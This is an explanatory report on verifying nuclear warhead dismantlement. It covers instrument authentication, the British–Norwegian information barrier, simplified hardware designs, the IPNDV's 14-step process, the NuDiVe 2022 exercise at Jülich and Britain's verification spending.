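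The bottom row of the table holds only if the inspectors recognise an alteration when they see it. If all ten copies have the same flaw and the inspectors' methods cannot detect it, opening three copies is no better than opening one, and the host succeeds every time. The flaw could be a deliberate change to a chip that both sides bought in good faith, or a mistake in the agreed design.

Random selection also fails if someone alters the chosen copy afterwards. In *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos warn against treating the method as a "panacea", because it replaces the problem of limited time and access with that of showing that neither copy has changed since the selection. Small modules help because they are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship home than a large neutron counter, but very small ones are easier to lose track of.

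### Keeping control of the instrument

After the selection, the inspectors must watch or seal both copies until they have finished with them. The Norwegian team practised this with seals in December 2010 and lost sight of the bag holding the seals. The UK-Norway Initiative judged that random selection had partly made up for using host equipment, but called the teams' management of equipment and data "unsatisfactory". By 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom were describing the process of authenticating equipment and then keeping custody of it as elaborate and slow.

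A final test in the host's building would help, but it is hard to arrange for a warhead instrument. MacArthur and colleagues explain that inspectors normally test a detector on a source it has not measured before. Here the source would be several kilograms of the host's plutonium or uranium, and the host would know which sample was in place. An electronic device could send imitation signals into the instrument, but this would not test the detector itself.

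Checking the software is harder still. A common method is to calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. *Cryptography for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) explains that this does not work on a computer the inspectors do not trust, because an altered computer can display the hash they expect. Tolk proposes including a key in the calculation and comparing the result with that of a trusted machine. If the inspectors choose a new key each time, the host cannot store the right answer in advance. But the host could still hide a clean copy of the software on the instrument and run the calculation on that.

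Vavrek and colleagues test the whole instrument instead. Before handing it over, the inspectors run it through a secret, random sequence of settings, including abnormal ones, and record the output. After the host gives up control of it, they repeat the sequence and check whether the two sets of readings differ by more than chance would explain.

To try this out, the team tampered with its own gamma-ray detector. It replaced functions in a standard software library that the measuring program used but left the program itself alone, so a hash of the program would not have changed. In one version, the altered library would count a tenth of the gamma rays twice during the hours of a scheduled inspection, so that a weapon with a tenth of its fissile material missing would appear complete. The new test detected both kinds of tampering the team tried.

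However, a host may refuse to hand back an instrument that has just measured a warhead. The inspectors could repeat the sequence just before the measurement instead, but would have to be sure that nobody touched the instrument in between. Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication "an open problem".

### The British–Norwegian instrument

Britain and Norway built their two prototypes in 2009 and completed a second joint system in 2010. The plutonium version is light, cheap and battery-powered, and its custom modules use standard commercial components. Kütt and Glaser identify its processor as the ATmega2560, a small chip that runs at 16 megahertz, much slower than a modern computer.

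The partners wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a high-level language that a trained reader can follow fairly easily. A program called a compiler translates the Ada into the binary code that the chip runs, so inspectors have to trust the compiler as well. The other is in assembly code, which is longer and more tedious to read but corresponds closely to the chip's own instructions, so inspectors can compare it with the binary code almost line by line. Norway and the United Kingdom described this experiment in 2015 but did not say which version had proved easier to check.

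Evans (2015), in *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers*, suggests using formal methods on this kind of software. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States was still looking for suitable tools in 2024. Its project, *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (2024), aims to show that the code in an arms control device does exactly what it should and nothing else, although such a proof would not reveal that someone had replaced the chip.

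Taking instruments apart would not reveal a mistake in the specification either, however many the two countries examined. Both versions of the British–Norwegian software carry out the same mathematical analysis, so an error in that analysis would affect every copy of both.

Publishing the design let other people look for such errors. In April 2015 the partners promised reports on the design, their analyses and their conclusions, and hoped that others would develop the technology further. By 2019, according to Kütt and Glaser, most of the circuit diagrams and software were freely available. A host could study them for weaknesses, but a host that had helped design the instrument would already know it well.

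Reistad and colleagues re-examined the project's plutonium data and found problems with the published method. Syed and colleagues tried the method on spent reactor fuel. Neither group was fully independent, because both included Styrkaar Hustveit, who had co-written the project's 2013 description of the instrument. Their results are good evidence that publication helps to find errors, but weaker evidence that outsiders will look for them.

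Norway and the United Kingdom stressed in 2015 that the instrument was a "research tool" and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They had also concluded that nobody can finish designing such an instrument before there is a treaty. The ways a host might tamper with it depend on who stores it, who operates it and how long the inspectors have with it, which the treaty's procedures will decide. They recommended that treaty partners begin with a joint specification covering the data, analysis, hardware, software and the instrument's whole working life. Meanwhile, non-nuclear-weapon states could study authentication methods without learning anything about weapons.

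### Simpler hardware

Commercial chips are convenient, but inspectors cannot fully examine them. Kowitt and colleagues explain that modern chips can have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small to show in X-ray images. In their view, no current technique can confirm that a microcontroller like the one in the British–Norwegian instrument contains no hidden circuits.

Designers of information barriers have often praised simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser found that few had achieved it. The table gives some of their examples.

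| Instrument | Fastest processor | Operating software |
|---|---|---|
| American system for the Trilateral Initiative, with five computers | 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| British–Norwegian information barrier | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Princeton's first prototype, 2015 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton's second prototype, 2019 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

Kütt and Glaser built the last of these around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser also think it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the chip to defeat an information barrier that nobody had yet thought of. Using the 6502 is a good way to guard against a flaw common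 to every copy, as long as the chips are that old or match the original design. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to check each chip, perhaps with an X-ray microscope.

The Princeton instrument compares an object with a template. It sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy bands, which takes two to three minutes at a typical count rate. It then calculates

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

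where *M* is the count in a band and *T* is the template's count. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band, a reading of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a reading of 10,500 adds 25. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed limit.

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the computer clearly distinguished the two. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, less than two pages of plain text. But a real instrument would also need a trusted detector, and inspectors would have to check the ready-made power supply on Kütt and Glaser's add-on cards and the separate chip that converts the detector's signals into numbers.

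Some researchers are moving towards more sophisticated computing. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) argues that custom hardware limits how much processing is possible and where it can take place. In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge method that uses deep learning. Neither approach would be easy to combine with a processor that inspectors can check transistor by transistor.

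Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have removed the computer from the instrument. They argue that vintage machines still run stored software that somebody has to authenticate. They add that all digital equipment contains parts too small to test individually, though this is not true of the 6502, which was designed when chip features were about eight micrometres wide. Their own circuit has about 500 separate components, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal.

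The circuit counts slow neutrons that have passed through an object in pulses. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 microseconds and, in a separate run, between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium has no such absorption. It blocks all other signals before anything can record them, and a row of small lights shows the count in binary. The first count rate divided by the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises.

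The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. As in Engel and Danagoulian's earlier method, a foil of undisclosed thickness in front of the object kept the counts from revealing the object's composition. The team used results from only two days, because the neutron source's output had varied by more than 15 per cent on another day. The team has not yet tested plutonium, or fakes that differ from the real item in shape.

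An analogue circuit is easier to check, but someone could still swap a component at the factory or during shipping. The 500 components do not include the detector, its power supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron source, all of which a host could alter. Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to certify the circuit or how often to repeat the checks, and they expect treaty negotiators to decide where the parts should come from.

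## Rehearsing the whole process with many states

Instruments provide information only about the object being measured. Inspectors also have to know that the object came from the host's arsenal, that nobody swapped it on the way, and that its plutonium did not go back into another weapon. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) has tried to work out how a team from many countries could follow a warhead through this whole process. Two of its members, Germany and France, have twice rehearsed the middle part. In the second rehearsal, in 2022, the inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement.

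### Who belongs to the Partnership

In late 2013, officials at the US State Department began to consider an informal group of countries that would look for solutions together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was then working on a two-year study that later recommended much the same thing, and the two projects merged. According to NTI, Rose Gottemoeller, then under secretary of state for arms control, announced the Partnership in December 2014. It first met in Washington in March 2015.

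The Partnership works in phases of several years. In each of the first two phases, three working groups did the technical work and reported to meetings of senior officials. Two countries led each group. In the first phase, for example, Australia and Poland led the work on inspections, and Sweden and the United States led the work on technology. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) records more than 50 working papers from those three years. The reports give the views of the experts who wrote them and do not commit any government.

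By 2019 the Partnership had 29 member countries, plus the European Union. The United States, Britain and France are the only nuclear-weapon states among them. China and Russia attended the first phase as observers, but according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, neither joined the second. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on the membership lists for either phase. Russia's absence matters most, because Russia and the United States hold most of the world's warheads. A future treaty would probably require Russia to accept procedures that its experts had not helped to write.

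The Partnership's non-nuclear membership is much broader than that of the British–Norwegian project. It includes Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, which do not rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence and have less reason than Norway to trust British or American scientists.

### The 14 steps

The partners divided the end of a warhead's life into 14 steps, and assumed that the host would make a declaration at each one.

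| Steps | What the host does | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Removes the warhead from its missile or aircraft and stores it at the base | The declaration, and the tags and seals that begin the chain of custody |
| 3–5 | Moves it to long-term storage and later to the dismantlement plant | Whether tags and seals are intact on arrival, and whether anything could leave the store unseen |
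| 6–7 | Stores it at the plant, then moves it to the dismantlement area | Tags, seals and records, and whether the container holds fissile material and explosives |
| 8 | Takes it apart out of the inspectors' sight | The empty room before and after, and everything that enters or leaves |
| 9–10 | Moves the separated parts into temporary storage at the plant | Seals, the storage building, and the contents of the containers from time to time |
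| 11–14 | Sends the parts to other sites, stores them and disposes of them | Seals and stores, and whether the fissile material stays out of weapons |

The first phase covered only steps 6 to 10, which the partners called the basic dismantlement scenario. On 27 June 2017, members of the three working groups spent a day talking through these steps in order. Dunn (2017) describes the discussion in *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*.

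At step 6 the warhead is already at the plant, in a closed container. Inspectors compare the container's unique identifier with the host's records and attach their own tags and seals. Their choice of tag is limited because an electronic one might send energy into the weapon. They then measure the contents through an information barrier. The participants expected to have the most confidence in measurements of plutonium, less in those of uranium, and the least in tests for explosives. In 2017 the partners knew of no suitable way to detect explosives inside a closed container without taking a swipe sample or damaging something. Knowing the container's weight and centre of gravity would help, but the host would probably classify both.

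For security reasons, inspectors are not allowed to watch the warhead move through the plant at step 7. They check the seals on its container when it leaves the store and again when it arrives outside the dismantlement room. If the seals are intact, the container is the one they measured at step 6, so that measurement still applies. The chain of custody lets inspectors keep relying on earlier findings in the same way at every later move.

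In Step 8, inspectors verify dismantlement by accounting for what enters and leaves the room. Before the warhead arrives, they sweep the room with detectors to check that it contains no fissile material or explosives. They put a portal monitor, a pair of detector columns, at the door and seal any other exits. The host's technicians then take the warhead in, work in private and bring out separate containers. If the fissile material is in one container, the explosives are in another and the inspectors find nothing left behind in a second sweep, they conclude that the technicians have taken the warhead apart.

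The poor tests for explosives weaken this conclusion. A host could put the intact warhead into the container labelled as fissile material, and a detector would still register plutonium. To rule this out, inspectors would need to show that the container held no explosives, or find other evidence, such as that the container was too small for a whole warhead. Participants in the 2017 discussion nevertheless thought the Partnership might later consider whether inspectors needed to monitor explosives at all.

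The partners accept that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because nobody outside the host's team sees the disassembly. They argue that many separate checks add up, and that a strong method can make up for a weak one. This is true when both methods cover the same event. If a seal and a camera each miss tampering one time in ten, and they fail independently, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But a perfect seal at step 9 cannot make up for ten unwatched minutes at step 8, and it does not help with the initialisation problem. Starting the chain of custody at the missile, in step 1, would help with that problem, but the partners set steps 1 to 5 aside in the first phase.

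At the end of the first phase, the partners concluded that existing ideas "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement". The walkthrough is weak support for this conclusion because it was a one-day discussion of lists of possible technologies, and its rules required participants to assume that the host would comply "fully and cooperatively" within the limits of safety and secrecy.

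### From one warhead to an arsenal

In the second phase, from 2018 to 2019, the partners extended their work to all 14 steps and to the declarations behind them. One group studied how to verify a state's claim about the total number of weapons it has. Inspectors can count weapons at declared sites, but they also need evidence that there are none anywhere else. Monitoring the dismantlement plant cannot provide that evidence, because a host could dismantle every declared warhead and still keep undeclared ones elsewhere. The group borrowed ideas from the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, under which states declare their tanks and aircraft and admit inspectors to check.

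The partners also began to test equipment. IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report* (2019) describes three technology trials:

- In June 2019 the Dutch research organisation TNO demonstrated X-ray, neutron and vapour methods for detecting explosives.
- In September, 30 people from ten countries spent two weeks at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in Mol, testing detectors on fresh reactor fuel that contained plutonium, behind several kinds of shielding.
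- In December, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories demonstrated muon tomography, which uses particles from cosmic rays to build a three-dimensional image of what is in a container. A host would need a very good information barrier before it let anyone do this to a warhead.

At a tabletop exercise in Utrecht in June 2019, more than 40 participants worked through a treaty that required a state to declare all its warheads and dismantle some of them. They then split into hosts and inspectors to consider how to dismantle hundreds of warheads in five years and what to do if the host refused access. They found that inspectors would have to choose what to check. For example, a treaty might not require a radiation measurement on every warhead.

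The 2017 walkthrough allowed 14 working days for each warhead. At that rate, a single dismantlement line working 250 days a year would finish about 18 warheads a year, or about 89 in five years. A state that had promised to dismantle 500 in that time would need about six lines running at once, each with inspectors, seals and equipment.

The Utrecht participants concluded that they could make these choices only for a particular imaginary country with its own weapons, bases and factories. Such a country became the basis of the third phase, which began in 2020. Hiroshima for Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions* lists a full case study of a nuclear-armed "Country X" among the phase's aims. The partners later developed a country called Ipindovia, with 1,000 warheads that it had to cut to 500. They held another tabletop exercise in Brussels in 2022, and NTI's *IPNDV Convenes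 in Budapest for Working Meeting* records meetings in Sydney that December and in Albuquerque and Budapest in 2023.

The partners had planned to present the results of the third phase before the 2025 NPT Review Conference, which the treaty's parties later postponed to 2026. In June 2024, more than 100 experts from 20 countries marked the Partnership's tenth anniversary in Geneva. At the time, NTI counted 30 partner countries and still described the Partnership as a joint project with the State Department. In 2026, VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* recommended that governments support both the Partnership and the UN's expert group on the same subject. That recommendation does not show how much the United States has contributed since its change of government in January 2025.

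### LETTERPRESS and the first exercise at Jülich

In October 2017 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held an exercise called LETTERPRESS in Britain. The four countries work together as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which is separate from the International Partnership. LETTERPRESS extended the British–Norwegian model from one nuclear-weapon state and one non-nuclear-weapon state to two of each. The NPT still prevented the use of real warhead designs, so the exercise could not establish whether inspectors would recognise a warhead. Some members of the Quad later joined the International Partnership's exercises and passed on their experience.

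France and Germany organised the first of those, NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), in September 2019. They held it in a working radiation protection area at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. Twenty-two people from 11 countries formed a host team, an inspection team and an evaluation team. After two days of training, they spent three days following detailed procedures for step 8.

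The 2019 exercise tested whether inspectors could maintain the chain of custody around a room they were not allowed to watch. The players used real detectors, and a radioactive source took the place of a warhead. IPNDV reports that the evaluators and players considered the inspection concepts sound but thought inspectors should focus more on the most important checks. Seals had taken a lot of time, and the players wanted more freedom to adapt the procedures.

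### What the organisers changed for 2022

The pandemic delayed the second exercise until 4–8 April 2022. Players again came from 11 countries and used the same building. The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* gives a full account. The organisers also published both teams' reports and the evaluators' criticisms, which is unusual in this field.

The source from 2019 stood in for the warhead. It was a solution of californium-252 and barium-133 that gave off roughly as much radiation as 50 grams of plutonium. A real warhead contains kilograms of plutonium, so a detector that can detect this source should easily detect an unshielded warhead. A shielded warhead would be harder to detect, because the portal monitor could detect 50 grams only if there was little material around it.

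As in 2019, the organisers could not handle explosives in the building, so they assumed that technicians had already removed them from the warhead. Removing the explosives is a central part of dismantlement. By the American definition, the object had been dismantled before it arrived, so the exercise tested only whether inspectors could follow the fissile material afterwards.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
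| Place of the inspection in the scenario | One of the first | A later one, with cameras, portal monitor and some seals already in place |
| Search of the room for hidden gamma-ray sources | A host moved a handheld detector along the walls and floor | A Japanese gamma camera took an image of the room |
| Identification of the warhead | Tags and seals | Also a template, measured with an American instrument |
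| Seal on the fissile material | Adhesive | Electronic, with a loop of optical fibre |
| Check on copied photographs and video | No hashes | Hashes, which reveal any change to a file |
| Instructions | Detailed procedures | Detailed procedures and a shorter checklist |

The American instrument, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), came from Sandia National Laboratories. Inspectors used it to compare the arriving warhead with a template from an earlier inspection. The comparison only has to show that the object is the same one as before, which is less ambitious than proving that it is a warhead.

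The electronic seal sends light through a fibre fastened around the container and records when it is opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses many of these seals in civil nuclear plants. To check the data files, a host calculated a hash on a computer that both sides had approved, while an inspector watched. Someone then read the hash out to the inspectors' office, where the team could repeat the calculation on the copy it received.

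The organisers also tried to make relations between the teams a little friendlier. Both teams ate lunch in the same place, but at separate tables, and they still stayed in different hotels. Some players from 2019 switched sides.

### Five days in April

The inspectors spent the first day and a half in training. On Tuesday afternoon the teams negotiated a plan and two inspectors toured the site. On Wednesday the inspectors checked the seals, portal monitor and five cameras. This took longer than they expected, partly because a host moved a camera they were verifying. They had meant to finish the first three steps of the plan that day but completed only two.

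The teams also argued about how many inspectors could attend sealing work. The detailed procedures allowed two, but the new checklist allowed one, and the hosts insisted on one for security. The inspectors wore full protective suits, which stopped them carrying away radioactive dust, and in the warm rooms they quickly overheated and became dizzy. They demanded a second inspector for safety. The hosts offered a second host instead, which would have left an inspector with no colleague to support their account in a dispute. The hosts eventually admitted a "floating" inspector who could watch and advise but not inspect. Meanwhile, as many as six hosts at a time surrounded a single inspector, because the organisers had not made clear whether technical staff counted towards the hosts' limit.

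On Thursday morning the inspectors swept the dismantlement and measurement rooms and found nothing suspicious. The warhead arrived, matched its template and went into the dismantlement room, where the hosts pretended to take it apart. Problems with the plan began after this step.

Under the procedure, the teams were supposed to seal the container of fissile material at once, in the dismantlement room, but they agreed to deal with the other containers first. The University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* includes the inspectors' account of what followed. The hosts would not let the inspectors into the dismantlement room to apply the electronic seal, so the inspectors were prepared to apply it in the measurement room, which they had swept. But the hosts thought the only laptop able to operate the seal was in the equipment room and that nobody could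 move it. A host told an inspector to have the container taken there. The inspector agreed without asking the team leader, and the unsealed container went into a room that nobody had swept.

The hosts maintained that an inspector had always been within sight of the container, but the camera footage showed otherwise. According to the inspectors who reviewed it, the container stood alone at the back of the room while the inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor. A host came in, searched through a box of equipment and left. Later the same host leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal.

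A second inspector arrived, sent most of the hosts out and brought in a fresh colleague. Then the only camera covering the container froze and went blank, so the inspectors could rely only on their own eyes. They put the gap at about 20 minutes, though the organisers described it as "a few minutes" in their summary.

The seal also failed to provide the evidence the inspectors needed. The first laptop belonged to a member of the host's staff, and the inspectors had never checked it. It did not show that the seal had closed properly. A second laptop, also unchecked, showed the seal as closed but gave no record of how it had closed. The evaluators pointed out that the first laptop could have tampered with the seal, and that the second might then have displayed the altered seal's output.

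The inspectors took the container to the measurement room and made a new template of it with TRIS. This would help at later steps, but it could not close the gap because there was no earlier template of the fissile material in this container to compare it with. If a host had removed some of the material in the equipment room, the new template would have recorded only what was left.

The container had left the building on its cart by the time the inspectors recognised the problem. They would have liked to measure it again on another cart and send the old cart through the portal monitor by itself, in case someone had attached material to it. On Friday they repeated the sweeps and told the hosts that they could not confidently confirm that nobody had diverted fissile material. The hosts were surprised. They accepted part of the blame but insisted that no diversion could have happened, and asked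 the imaginary treaty's commission to decide.

### What the evaluators found

Four evaluators, from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, observed both teams and questioned the players before and after. Three of them had taken part in the 2019 exercise. The evaluators blamed the result mostly on poor preparation. In 2019 the teams had met several times beforehand, but the pandemic prevented this in 2022, and team members kept changing. The organisers expected players to study the procedures on their own. Four of the six inspectors who answered the first questionnaire had little experience of verification or little technical understanding, and two of the four hosts who answered called themselves novices.

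The checklist made matters worse. The organisers had written it in response to complaints in 2019 that the procedures were too complicated, and meant it as a reminder for people who already knew the details. But the new teams used it as their main guide, and they did not know enough to see that moving the container was a serious departure from the plan.

The evaluators also found practical faults that better-trained people might have encountered:

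- The inspectors' telephone did not work at first, and hosts sometimes passed on messages without letting an inspector speak to the team leader.
- Inspectors put seals on far more places than necessary because nobody had told them the size of the object. They did not know whether it would fit through an air hose.
- The organisers had no time for a full trial run. TRIS arrived with so many loose screws that Sandia's staff had to put it back together.
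- The inspectors did not keep TRIS under continuous control.

The evaluators thought this last fault could be worse than the loss of one warhead's plutonium. A host that altered the instrument used to recognise warheads could pass off fakes for years. Designers of information barriers have worried about this too, but here the concern arose from ordinary confusion in a crowded room.

In 2019 the players had wanted more flexibility, but after 2022 the evaluators wanted stricter procedures, two inspectors for every task and a "controller" who could intervene when players strayed from the plan. The organisers agreed that with a controller the inspection "might have been 'a full success'". A real inspection has no neutral referee, though a controller would make an exercise run more smoothly and could reasonably stop novices wasting a day. The evaluators suggested that, when the laptop failed,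 a controller could have told the inspectors to assume that they had seen proper verification. That would have kept the exercise on schedule, but it would also have removed one of the week's most instructive problems.

More practice is a better remedy. By 2024 the organisers had a virtual-reality version of the exercise, which players could use to learn the building and the order of the steps before they put on a suit. IPNDV planned to show it at its anniversary meeting.

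### Whether multilateral verification is possible

The partners' five practical activities support the claim that people from many countries can learn a common set of procedures and carry them out together in a controlled nuclear area. At the end of 2019 the partners stated that the activities had demonstrated something broader, that "multilateral verification of nuclear dismantlement is possible", although it would be challenging. The activities do not show this, because none of them involved a warhead or a facility that handles warheads. One was a discussion, three were trials of detectors, and NuDiVe followed a small radioactive source through a mock disassembly.

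The 2022 failure does not prove the opposite. Permanent inspectors would know their procedures, and a serious inspectorate would not let a host use a personal laptop to close the most important seal. The gamma camera worked well, and the portal monitor and handheld detectors responded correctly to the source. The evaluators still considered the Partnership's concepts sound.

But some of the causes would also trouble professionals. Equipment breaks, suits are hot, hosts limit the number of inspectors, and a helpful host may suggest a shortcut that an inspector is too busy to question. As far as anyone knows, the hosts at Jülich were honest, but the inspection could not confirm this. If this happened with only one warhead in 50, a treaty that covered 500 warheads would produce ten unresolved cases. The parties would need an agreed way to recover from a broken chain of custody, which the exercise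 lacked. A simple first step would be to keep every container in the building until the inspectors had reviewed the footage. At Jülich, this would have let them check the cart, but they still could not have established whether anything had left the container before they made the new template.

Neither NuDiVe exercise measured how well the procedures detect cheating. The organisers' account of the 2022 exercise mentions no secret attempt by the hosts to divert the source, and the inspectors' suspicions arose from accidents. Field Test 34 included real cheating, and a future exercise could do the same by giving one host a second source and secret instructions to get it past the portal monitor.

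In the British–Norwegian exercise of 2009, the hosts' openness contributed to the inspectors' high confidence. At Jülich in 2022, the inspectors praised the hosts' cooperation but refused to confirm the dismantlement after looking at the footage, even though the organisers were visibly disappointed. Nobody had planned this as a test, but a treaty with many parties would depend on inspectors who are willing to withhold confirmation even when the hosts cooperate.

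## What the research has achieved without a treaty

These procedures and instruments have not been used under a treaty, so nobody can judge them by whether they have detected cheating. The research might still have produced smaller results: tools an inspector could use, procedures that governments have agreed on, people trained to follow them, and more countries able to take part. It might also have made governments more willing to negotiate about warheads. It has done well at bringing in more countries and poorly at producing tools, and it has had almost no visible effect on negotiations.

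### Tools, procedures and people

The British–Norwegian information barrier is the most thoroughly published tool from either programme. The two governments closed the project in 2016 and put the design, code, performance data and their studies of software authentication on a public website. Plant reports that members of the International Partnership have used the barrier to start technical discussions, but that it has not become central to later research. After nine years, the two countries had a laboratory instrument but had not solved the problem of authenticating it for a real inspection.

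The UK-Norway Initiative (2016) described this work as "concrete progress", made without sharing information that could help anyone build a weapon. That is fair if progress includes discovering problems, because the exercises exposed many that do not appear in a diagram of the process. It would be an overstatement if it meant that the equipment was ready for inspectors.

Procedures have spread further. Plant traces the International Partnership's 14 steps largely to a British concept, and the Partnership's members have used them as a common outline ever since. However, a treaty needs a protocol, a detailed text setting out what inspectors and hosts may do at each step. The four countries behind the LETTERPRESS exercise (Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden) at first promised a "model verification protocol", but by 2018 they were promising "model verification strategies" instead.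 Plant suspects that Britain and the United States had become uneasy about anything that looked like a real commitment. One changed word is weak evidence, but by 2019 the group had also not published a detailed report on LETTERPRESS, whereas Britain and Norway had reported on their own exercises at length.

LETTERPRESS trained people for two weeks at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base, where the players handled cases and containers from the WE177, a British bomb that left service in 1998. A senior Swedish participant told Plant that they had learned more there than in any other two weeks. Britain had wanted an exercise it could repeat for arms control professionals from many countries, but Plant thought the cost made this unlikely. Skills fade without practice, as the inexperienced teams at Jülich showed in 2022. Britain also seems to have done its research without the military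 unit that carries out its existing arms control commitments, so the people who already knew how to run inspections were not learning to inspect warheads.

Wider participation is the clearest success. In its report to the 2010 NPT conference, the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) encouraged other countries to contribute, and many have. LETTERPRESS was the first time the United States did verification research with non-nuclear-weapon states, and the International Partnership has about 30 members. The main gaps in participation are Russia and China. British scientists held an exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratory in the mid-2010s, but the two governments have disclosed almost nothing about it beyond its location, Mianyang.

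No negotiations on dismantling warheads have taken place since the research began, so it has had none to influence. It could still have affected what governments build. In 2009 British ministers promised to consider how the design of MENSA, a new plant for assembling and dismantling warheads, "might help to facilitate the future verification of weapons dismantlement". Plant finds this too weak and wants Britain to treat inspection as a core requirement when it designs nuclear buildings and warheads. A replacement for the Trident warhead could remain in service into the last quarter of this century. If its designers do not plan for inspections now, a government that wants a treaty in 2060 may be unable to admit inspectors without giving away secrets.

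### What Britain spent and what it bought

British ministers have occasionally told Parliament what the programme cost. In 2008 they expected total spending since the programme began to pass £3 million by the following spring. Spending was £2.227 million in the financial year 2010–11 and £2.125 million in 2011–12. From these figures Plant estimates a budget of £2–3 million a year. Spending must have been lower in the earliest years, since £3 million over nearly a decade averages about a third of a million pounds a year.

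This was between 0.05 and 0.075 per cent of what the government spent on nuclear weapons in an average year, so Britain spent at least £1,300 on its weapons for every pound it spent on learning how to verify their removal. Plant calculates a share of less than 0.01 per cent, but that figure compares one year of research with ten years of the weapons budget, which was a little over £40 billion. Over two five-year periods, the United States gave around $5 million a year to groups of universities working on verification, which is more than Britain's whole programme cost. Britain paid for university research only through subcontracts from AWE.

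Plant describes Britain's record as a "mixed scorecard". Britain knew more in 2019 than in 1998 and deserved praise for working on practical problems with non-nuclear-weapon states. But it had not become the "disarmament laboratory" that Margaret Beckett promised, and it lacked the "significant national capability" that the 1998 defence review had promised for when British weapons entered negotiations. Plant concludes that for most of its existence the programme served diplomacy more than technical progress. Britain was happy to discuss dismantlement, which nobody expected soon, but less happy when the work came closer to what a government might have to do. One example was LETTERPRESS, which dealt with withdrawing warheads from deployment, a more immediate problem for arms control.

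According to Plant's history, cooperation that the British and Norwegian governments had approached nervously in 2007 seemed ordinary by 2019. If the aim was to make such cooperation normal, the research produced a diplomatic result at little expense. The American government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had their own reasons for founding the larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, so the British–Norwegian work was probably not its only cause, but that work had already provided a working example.

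The reply does not answer the complaint about capability. Plant rejects the defence that spending more would have been wasteful when Britain was unlikely to join a nuclear arms control agreement soon. Plant argues that a new government might want verified reductions, or relations might improve suddenly, and expertise takes years to build. Partners might also become skilled enough to decide that Britain cared more about being seen to work on verification than about doing it. This argument seems right, although it does not settle how much Britain should have spent. The low budget shows that verification was a low priority, but not that the people running the programme were insincere.

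### The case for starting before a treaty

Supporters of this research seldom set out their argument in full. It depends on three premises:

1. States would accept deeper cuts in nuclear weapons if they could check that others were making them too.
2. They cannot check at present because the technical means are missing.
3. Methods developed before a treaty will fit the treaty when it comes.

If all three are true, research done now brings deeper cuts closer.

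The history of disarmament suggests that a lack of verification does not hold back cuts. The United States dismantled thousands of warheads with no foreign inspector present. Britain gave up all but one type of nuclear weapon and reduced its stockpile, also without verification. According to Plant, the "Moscow criterion", the requirement that British missiles can penetrate the defences around the Russian capital, limits further British cuts. Plant warned in 2019 that a British government might one day decide it needed more warheads than it had. In March 2021 the government did so, raising its ceiling to 260 warheads instead of coming down to 180 as planned. A treaty that reduced Russian forces and restrained Russian missile defences might have changed that decision, but a better information barrier would not have. Britain would have wanted to verify such a treaty, but it would have had to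 cover much more than warheads.

Verification matters more as arsenals shrink. If a state secretly kept 50 warheads, they would add about 3 per cent to its force under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but would double its force under an agreement limiting every state to 50. A government that can accept the uncertainty today might refuse to accept it when arsenals are close to zero. The premise is therefore more plausible for the last stages of disarmament than for the next agreement, and research aimed at those stages may not be used for a long time.

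Political efforts have also failed where the technical means existed. The Trilateral Initiative ended even though its experts considered the technical solutions adequate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments completed in 1996, has a worldwide monitoring network, including 13 facilities on British territory. Australia's delegate reported in the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. It is still not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States, which is not currently pursuing ratification.

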